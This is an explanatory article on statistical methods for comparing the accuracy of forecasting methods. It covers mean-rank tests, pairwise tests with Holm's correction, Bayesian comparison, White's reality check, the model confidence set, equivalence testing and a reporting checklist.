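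The Open Forecasting blog post *Accuracy of forecasting methods* compares four simulated methods on 100 series. The true median error is 1 for Methods 1, 3 and 4, and 1.2 for Method 2. In Nemenyi's test, Method 2 is significantly worse than Methods 1 and 3, but Method 4 does not differ significantly from Method 1 or Method 2. A second version of the test, a regression on the ranks, has narrower intervals and shows a significant difference between Methods 2 and 4. Its critical value rises less with the number of methods, so it gives less protection against false positives.

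The post describes the Friedman test as a comparison of medians, which is only roughly right. The test compares mean ranks. A method's mean rank is 1 plus the average number of rivals that beat it on a series, which depends on the whole distribution of errors. With two methods, the Friedman test is equivalent to the sign test, and with more methods it still doesn't account for the size of each win.

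### The M3 conclusions

In 2005, Koning and colleagues applied multiple comparisons to the M3 results, testing each method against the best one and against the average of all the methods. Their results supported most of the organisers' conclusions. Some methods were significantly more accurate than others, but complicated methods were no more accurate than simple ones. The error measures were also significantly related to each other, so the choice of measure mattered less than it might have.

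Koning and colleagues found that one of the organisers' conclusions, that a combination of methods was more accurate than the methods it combined, "was not proven". Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researcher behind the original sMAPE, later attacked the whole reanalysis.

Combinations may still be better despite the lack of proof, and an advantage of this kind is especially hard to detect from mean ranks. With 24 methods, Nemenyi's formula assumes that the gap between two methods' ranks on a series has a standard deviation of 10 places, which gives a critical difference of about 0.66 on 3,003 series. A combination and its components make similar forecasts, so the gap between their ranks will often vary much less. If its standard deviation were only 5 places, a direct paired test could detect a mean gap of about 0.18. The claim is also demanding because the combination has to beat its best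 component as well as the average one.

### How the other methods change the verdict

In a mean-rank test, whether method A differs significantly from method B depends partly on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against using such tests for this reason. Their examples compare classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, but the arithmetic is the same for forecasting methods.

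In the first example, A and B each win on ten of 20 data sets by the same margin, so a direct test of the two gives p = 1. Adding three more methods to the comparison leaves the results of A and B unchanged but changes their ranks. On the first ten data sets, B now ranks first and A last, four places apart. On the other ten, A ranks one place ahead of B. B's mean rank is therefore 1.5 places better than A's. The critical difference is 1.4, so the test now finds B significantly better.

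A reviewer of the paper pointed out how easily this could happen in practice, because authors often compare a new method and several weaker variants of it with an existing method. Suppose the new method A has four variants and beats the existing method B on 40% of 200 series. When A wins, its variants also beat B, so B comes last, five places behind A. When B wins, A comes second, one place behind. A's mean rank is then 1.6 and B's is 3.0. The difference exceeds the critical difference of 0.53, so A is significantly better by Nemenyi's test, even though B is significantly better by the sign test (p of about 0.006).

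The other methods can also hide a real difference between A and B. In the second example of Benavoli and colleagues, B is better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other methods are far better than both. Those three always take the first three places, so A and B are always one place apart in the last two. But the mean-rank test's formula for five methods uses a variance of 5 for the difference in ranks instead of 1. With 20 data sets, the sign test detects the difference 94% of the time and the mean-rank test 4.6% of the time.

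The same instability occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 data sets, including naive Bayes and a refinement of it called hidden naive Bayes. When these two were compared alongside two of the other five classifiers, the difference between them was significant for seven of the ten possible choices. Wilcoxon's test on the pair gives p = 0.0002 whichever other classifiers are included.

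They therefore recommend testing each pair directly, with Wilcoxon's test if the differences are symmetric and the sign test if not, and then correcting for the number of pairs. Holm's method is a good choice for the correction. Adding methods still changes the cut-offs, but it no longer changes the p-values and cannot turn a loss into a significant win. Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate by itself, so the analyst can skip the Friedman test.

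*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) warns that researchers can skew mean-rank diagrams, deliberately or by accident, by their choice of methods. It proposes a matrix of pairwise results instead. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) also warns that adding or removing a single method can change the conclusions about the others.

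Mean ranks are still a reasonable way to summarize who placed best in a contest with a fixed list of entrants, but they are a poor basis for claiming that one method is more accurate than another. *MARS* adds that Nemenyi's test often misses real differences when there are few data sets, because it applies a single threshold to every pair.

### Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analysis replaces the p-value with a probability that one method is better, given the data and some prior assumptions. In their tutorial, Benavoli and colleagues also define a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers they use differences of up to one percentage point in accuracy. Their Bayesian version of Wilcoxon's test

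1. gives every observed difference a random weight, and adds one artificial difference of zero with about half the usual weight, which represents the prior assumption;
2. takes all the pairs of differences and works out the weighted share whose average favours the first method by more than a point, favours the second by more than a point, or falls in between;
3. notes which of the three shares is largest;
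4. repeats this 150,000 times and reports how often each outcome came out largest.

They compared five classifiers on 54 data sets, which makes ten pairs. The table shows five of them.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 0.000001 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.067 | 97% | 2% | 2% |
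| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.46 | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last row, which compares the decision-tree programs J48 and J48 grafted, is the best argument for the approach. The two programs differ so consistently that the p-value is tiny, but the difference is too small to matter. The second and fourth rows both have large p-values, but the Bayesian analysis finds strong evidence of equivalence in one and very little in the other.

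The result depends only slightly on the artificial difference. Moving it from zero to an extreme value lowers the 90% in the first row to 89% in one direction and leaves it at 90% in the other. The largest change in the table is for naive Bayes and J48, where the 77% becomes 73% or 80%.

Analysts who use these probabilities to compare many methods still need to think about false positives, although Benavoli and colleagues argue otherwise. They analyse each pair separately, with a prior that has very little influence. For a related test on a single data set, they point out that the probabilities under their chosen prior are numerically equivalent to p-values. An analyst who looks through 45 such probabilities and reports the highest is still snooping. The region of practical equivalence helps, since chance differences in a large collection are usually small. A model that estimated all the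 methods' accuracies together and pulled extreme estimates towards the average would deal with the problem more directly.

### One benchmark and many rivals

Rank-based procedures ignore the size of the errors, and all the tests described so far assume independent series. Economists have developed procedures that compare losses directly and allow for dependence over time. They use one loss per method and date, such as the average scaled error over all series at that date. Averaging across series first deals with dependence between them, as it does for two methods.

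White's *reality check* compares one benchmark with many rivals. Its null hypothesis is that no rival has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. For each rival and date, the gain is the benchmark's loss minus the rival's. With T dates, the analyst

1. computes each rival's mean gain, multiplies it by √T, and keeps the largest result, V;
2. resamples the dates in blocks of neighbouring dates, which preserves correlation over time, and uses the same dates for every method, which preserves correlation between methods;
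3. subtracts each rival's original mean gain from its resampled mean gain, multiplies by √T, and keeps the largest result, V*;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and takes the share of V* values that are at least as large as V as the p-value.

After the subtraction in step 3, the resamples show how large the best gain would tend to be if every rival only matched the benchmark. Since the analyst picks the largest gain in each resample as well as in the real data, the p-value allows for the search across rivals. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews later versions, including ones that allow for error in estimating each model's parameters.

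The reality check loses power if the list contains poor rivals, so someone could protect a benchmark by adding them. A hopeless method has no chance of producing the largest gain in the real data, but step 3 shifts its mean gain to zero, so it can produce the largest V*. Suppose the list has one good rival and eight hopeless ones, and all the gains are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The good rival needs a t above about 2.42 to be significant in a one-sided 5% test, compared with 1.64 if it were the only rival.

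*A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (Hansen, 2005) keeps White's null hypothesis but makes two changes. In steps 1 and 3, it divides each mean gain by its standard error, so a rival with very noisy losses cannot dominate the maximum. In step 3, it no longer shifts a rival's mean gain up to zero if the rival is clearly worse than the benchmark, which with 100 dates means a t below about −1.75. Such a rival keeps its deficit in the resamples and rarely produces the maximum, so the required t in the example falls back towards 1.64. The test is more powerful than the reality check and depends less on which poor methods are in the list.

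As Bauer notes, both tests can only show that at least one rival beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended White's test in 2005 to identify which rivals do. Their procedure sets aside the rivals that pass the first cut-off, computes a lower cut-off for the rest, and repeats until no more rivals pass. It works like Holm's method, but its cut-offs account for the correlation between the rivals' losses.

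### The model confidence set

Sometimes there is no natural benchmark, and the analyst just wants to know which method is best. The data may not be able to settle that. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose a procedure that returns a set of methods containing the best one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The null hypothesis at each step is that all the methods still in the set have the same expected loss. The analyst

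1. starts with all the methods;
2. computes each method's loss minus the average loss of the set at every date, and from these differences a t statistic for each method;
3. takes the largest t, which belongs to the method that looks worst;
4. uses a block bootstrap to find how large this largest t would be if all the methods in the set were equally accurate;
5. removes that method if its t is beyond the 95th percentile and goes back to step 2, or stops if it is not.

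The methods that remain when testing stops form the 95% model confidence set. A sequence of tests would usually accumulate false positives, but this one stops at the first non-significant result. With a large sample, the tests will remove the poor methods first. Once only the best methods remain, the null hypothesis is true, and the chance of wrongly removing one of them is about 5%. If there is only one best method, the probability that the set contains it approaches 100% as the sample grows.

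Each method also gets a p-value, which is the largest p-value from the tests up to and including the one that removes it. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, the first four tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03. The third method removed gets 0.04, because at any level below 0.04 the procedure would stop before removing it. This p-value is not the probability that the method is the best.

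A large set means that the data could not distinguish the methods. Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to models of US inflation that James Stock and Mark Watson had compared in 1999. The set contained only a few models in an early period of volatile inflation, but in a later, calmer period the losses contained little information about which model was best. The forecast that next year's inflation will match last month's rate was in neither period's set. A similar forecast, which uses the inflation rate over the past year, had the lowest squared error of all in the later period. Earlier studies disagreed about whether economic models could beat a no-change forecast because they used different versions of it. Stock and Watson used the first and concluded that models could beat it, while other researchers used the second and concluded that they hardly could.

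The procedure inherits the weaknesses of the t statistic, so it may keep a method that has the highest average loss because of occasional enormous losses. The theory requires the differences in loss to meet a condition slightly stronger than finite variance and to behave the same way throughout the sample. Bauer found that the procedure has the same trouble as the Diebold–Mariano test with models that understate the risk of extreme losses, and he advises caution with both bootstrapped and normal cut-offs.

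Another option is to test jointly whether all the methods have equal expected loss. *Statistical tests for multiple forecast comparison* extends the Diebold–Mariano test to three or more models in this way. The result does not depend on the order of the models, but the test rejects too often in moderate samples, and a correction only partly fixes this. The test also requires estimating how the methods' losses vary together, which is unreliable with many methods and few dates. A significant result does not show which method is worst.

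All these procedures also work for forecasts of a whole probability distribution. The analyst replaces the forecast error with a score such as the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the absolute error to distributions (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). Their survey, *Beyond Point Forecasts*, lists the model confidence set and multiple comparisons with the best among the procedures for comparing larger groups of methods.

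### Choosing a procedure

| Question | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Does any rival beat the benchmark? | Hansen's test of superior predictive ability |
| Which rivals beat the benchmark? | Paired tests against the benchmark with Holm's correction, or Romano and Wolf's procedure |
| Which pairs of methods differ? | Paired tests of all pairs with Holm's correction |
| Which methods could be the best? | Model confidence set |
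| On which of many regions or products does A beat B? | Separate tests with Benjamini and Hochberg's correction |

The paired tests can be t-tests, Wilcoxon tests or Diebold–Mariano tests, depending on the target quantity and the dependence in the data. The bootstrap procedures apply to questions about the mean loss. They need enough dates to resample, and eight quarterly averages are too few. With only one date, the analyst can resample series or regions instead if they are plausibly independent.

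Comparing each method only with a benchmark takes fewer series than comparing all pairs, because it involves fewer tests. With ten methods, including the benchmark, there are nine such tests instead of 45. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference with Bonferroni's correction, the analyst needs about 1.7 times as many series for nine tests as for a single test, and about 2.1 times as many for 45. Authors who propose a new method usually care only about the comparisons that involve it, so they have little reason to test the other pairs.

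Before seeing the results, the analyst also has to decide which tests to correct together. If a better result on either MASE or RMSSE, at either short or long horizons, would count as evidence that a method is better, the correction should cover all four tests. An analyst who names MASE averaged over all horizons as the main measure in advance can report the other results as supporting detail, without correcting the main test for them.

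## Size of the difference, equivalence and what to report

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. Suppose method A's weighted MAPE is on average 0.05 percentage points higher than B's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 2,500 series, the standard error is 5/√2,500 = 0.1, so t is 0.5 and p is 0.62. With the same gap but 100,000 series, as many as in the M4 competition, the standard error is 0.016, t is 3.2 and p is 0.002.

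With few series, even a large gap may not be significant. A gap of 2 points, forty times as large, gives t = 1.4 and p = 0.19 on a dozen series with the same standard deviation.

Hewamalage and colleagues don't see it as a fault of the test that tiny differences can be significant, since more data make a result more reliable. That is correct if the series are independent. But if the differences had a correlation of just 0.01 with each other, the standard error would be about 0.5 and t only 0.1, so it makes sense to check for dependence before discussing whether a tiny difference matters.

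Whether the difference matters depends on what it is worth to the people using the forecasts. If a firm estimates that each point of error costs it €40,000 a year, the 0.05 points are worth €2,000, and the 95% interval from the 100,000 series runs from about €800 to €3,200. Switching methods may cost more than that. Hyndman (2026) makes this point about large pretrained models in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*. A model that leads slightly on MASE but takes ten times as long to run may be the wrong choice. Lower error also does not always lead to better decisions. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of retail data in which simple methods could beat sophisticated ones when judged by the resulting stock decisions.

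A significant lead may also not hold on new data. Hyndman cites a survey of 401 data sets used across 22 pretrained forecasting models, which found that only 6% of the data sets had never appeared in any model's training data.

### Armstrong's case against testing

In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Scott Armstrong (2001) considered significance tests useful for comparing reasonable methods on small samples. He thought they were little help on the 1,001 series of the first Makridakis competition, where nearly every difference would be significant. He went further in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2007), arguing that researchers should never use the tests to report scientific findings.

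Armstrong objects that researchers choose null hypotheses for their simplicity, so they often learn nothing new by rejecting one. Journals are biased against papers that fail to reject, and reviewers misread the results of tests. Researchers are also tempted to stop once they have a significant result, before working out how much a method improves accuracy and under what conditions.

He adds that tests can make forecasts worse. In a 2003 simulation by Goodwin and Lawton, correcting all judgmental forecasts for systematic bias gave better accuracy than using a significance test to decide which to correct. For model selection, Costantini and Kunst (2021), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, simulated a rule that requires a significant gain before choosing a model. The rule can favour the simpler model by default, and in many settings it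 did not improve accuracy.

Armstrong's main example is Koning and colleagues' reanalysis of the M3 competition. They considered the advantage of combined forecasts unproven after asking whether the combination beat all three of its components. Armstrong replies that forecasters rarely know in advance which component will be best, so they should compare the combination with a typical one. On M3, the combination's error was 4.7% lower than the typical component's. He lists 30 earlier comparisons in which combining reduced the typical component's error every time, by 3.4% to 24.2% and by 12.5% on average. Some used as few as six forecasts, and he fears that significance tests would have led researchers to discard them.

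The perfect record is to be expected when the combination is a simple average of the forecasts, because its absolute error can never exceed the average absolute error of the components. With an actual of 100 and forecasts of 90 and 120, the components miss by 15 on average and the combination, 105, misses by 5. If both forecasts are too high, the combination's error equals the average error. The same limit applies to MAPE and squared error. Armstrong is therefore right that testing this claim would be pointless and that only the size of the gain is informative. Whether a combination beats its best component is an empirical question, however, and Koning and colleagues had good reason to test it.

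Armstrong is more convincing on the error measures, because the "significant agreement" that Koning and colleagues found among them can still be weak. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong gives the correlations between rankings of 11 methods under six measures, based on 18 yearly series. They ranged from −0.31 to 0.83, with a median of 0.40, so switching measures could easily change which method ranks first.

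### The replies

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published commentaries by Keith Ord, Paul Goodwin and Herman Stekler in the same issue. Stekler was one of the four researchers behind the M3 reanalysis. Armstrong summarised the commentaries in his rejoinder, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007). All three commentators agreed that researchers often misuse the tests and that readers misinterpret even those done properly. Two rejected his main claim, that the tests are unnecessary even when used and interpreted correctly.

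The best argument for testing is that some method always comes first, whether or not it is better. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable. A method can beat the naive forecast there only by luck, but in a finite sample some methods will. A table of percentage gains would not show that those gains came from luck. Tests can also identify the methods that cannot be distinguished from the best one on the available data, so a user can pick the simplest or cheapest.

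Armstrong's proposals leave room for this, because he recommends confidence intervals, and a 95% interval based on the t distribution excludes zero exactly when the 5% t-test is significant. His real objection is to reporting whether a difference is significant without reporting its size. He also recommends replications, which are better evidence than any single test, but an analyst with one collection of series usually has to decide before anyone has replicated the result. It seems best to report the difference and its interval first, then the p-value.

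### When the test finds nothing

A non-significant result does not prove that two methods are equally good, as a study from November 2026 shows. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They trained 24 configurations of two types of neural network, the plain recurrent network (RNN) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), 30 times each. Over the 966 trading days of the test period, the naive forecast, which repeats today's close, had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 53.16 index points, and every configuration did worse on average.

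Sitaula and Opitz then took the best configuration of each type, averaged its forecasts over ten training runs and used a Diebold–Mariano test to compare the average with the naive forecast. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the 95% interval for the difference in squared error as a percentage of the naive forecast's mean squared error. Positive values mean the network is worse.

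| Network | RMSE | Test statistic | p | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.90 | 1.35 | 0.178 | −1.3% to +6.9% |
| RNN | 53.71 | 1.15 | 0.250 | −1.5% to +5.6% |

Sitaula and Opitz write that these p-values do not show that the networks match the naive forecast, because the test set lacks the power to detect a meaningful difference. The LSTM could plausibly be almost 7% worse. If it is truly 2.8% worse, as measured, a test would need about 4,200 trading days, or more than 16 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

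The intervals rule out a large improvement, which matters because earlier studies had reported errors 30% to 40% below the naive forecast's. Sitaula and Opitz attribute such figures largely to smoothing the test data, leaving out the naive forecast and reporting only the best of many training runs. The best of their own 180 runs of single-layer RNNs had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly below the naive forecast's. So the study is fairly good evidence that these networks add little, but weak evidence that they are as accurate as the naive forecast.

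### Testing for equivalence

To show that two methods are equally accurate for practical purposes, the analyst has to reverse the usual null hypothesis. The first step is to choose a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is then that the true mean difference is at least Δ in one direction or the other, and the analyst tries to reject it with *two one-sided tests*. With SE for the standard error of the mean difference d̄, the statistics are

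t₁ = (d̄ + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (d̄ − Δ) / SE

The methods are equivalent at the 5% level if t₁ is above the one-sided cut-off (1.645 for large n) and t₂ is below minus that cut-off. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the mean difference lies between −Δ and Δ.

Running two tests does not require a correction for multiple testing, because both have to be significant. If the true difference is exactly Δ, the analyst can declare equivalence only if the second test falsely rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time.

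The table applies a margin of 0.2 points to the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 5 throughout.

| Series | Mean difference | p for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.00 | 0.19 | −0.6 to 4.6 | no |
| 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.62 | −0.11 to 0.21 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.03 to 0.13 | yes |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.02 to 0.08 | yes |

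With 2,500 series, the analyst can show neither a difference nor equivalence. With 100,000, both tests are significant. These results don't conflict, because the methods differ by too little to matter. Even if the two methods had exactly the same mean error, the analyst would need about 5,400 series for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within ±0.2.

The analyst has to choose the margin before seeing the results. With a margin of 0.25 instead of 0.2, the methods would count as equivalent on 2,500 series. With a margin of 5% of the naive forecast's squared error, the LSTM in the stock-index study would not count as equivalent to the naive forecast, because its 90% interval reaches 6.2%.

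Ideally the margin is based on the costs of the decision, but researchers often don't know them. *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025), a paper on neural networks for solving differential equations, sets the margin at a fifth of the baseline's smallest error across all test cases, following the 20% rule used in drug equivalence studies. Choosing such a formula in advance leaves the analyst less room for manipulation. But this margin depends on the baseline's easiest test case, where the error may be tiny, and is unrelated to the size of difference a user would notice.

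If the analyst ignores shocks that the series share, the interval will be too narrow and the methods will look equivalent too easily.

### A checklist

*Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of Federal Reserve deliberations and the risk of weak economic growth, is a good model for reporting. It gives each gain as a percentage reduction in loss, and it fixed its design and tests in dated records before any forecast existed. It applies Holm's correction when several related signals face the same test. Because its one-year-ahead forecasts overlap, it also checks the results with a bootstrap that resamples blocks of neighbouring dates.

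The following list is for writing a comparison or judging someone else's. Each item includes what a reader should suspect if it is missing.

1. The target quantity and the main error measure, with evidence that the analyst fixed them in advance, such as the dated protocol of the TimesFM-3 study. Otherwise the paper may feature whichever measure favoured the new method. Results on other measures are still useful beside the main one.

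2. The number of series, and also the number of independent clusters and dates. If only the first number appears, the standard error is probably too small, and the result may reflect one unusual quarter. Few dates can mislead even without a formal test. Armstrong describes Focus Forecasting, a procedure that tests alternative methods on only three monthly forecasts. On 68 monthly series, its median percentage error was 18% higher than that of a standard smoothing method.

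3. The estimated difference and its interval, in units that matter to the user, such as money, stock or a percentage of the benchmark's error. When a paper gives only a small p-value, the difference may be trivial. When it reports "no significant difference" without an interval, there may have been too little data to find one. A claim of equivalence also needs a margin, and if the paper gives none, it has probably just failed to find a difference.

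4. A plot of the differences. Its absence may hide a long tail on one side, in which case the p-value may be wrong.

5. The result without the most extreme series, beside the full result. If it is missing, a handful of series may have decided the outcome. In 1986, Arnold Zellner concluded from the RMSE that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the first Makridakis competition. Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that large errors on just five of the 1,001 series had produced this result.

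6. A second test with a different target, such as a sign test beside a t-test. Without one, a method that wins on average may lose on most series, or a method that usually wins may occasionally fail badly.

7. The number of comparisons made and the correction used. The count should include variants, error measures, horizons and training runs that did not make it into the paper. If it is missing, the reported winner may be the luckiest of many attempts, like the one RNN run in 180 that looked better than the naive forecast.
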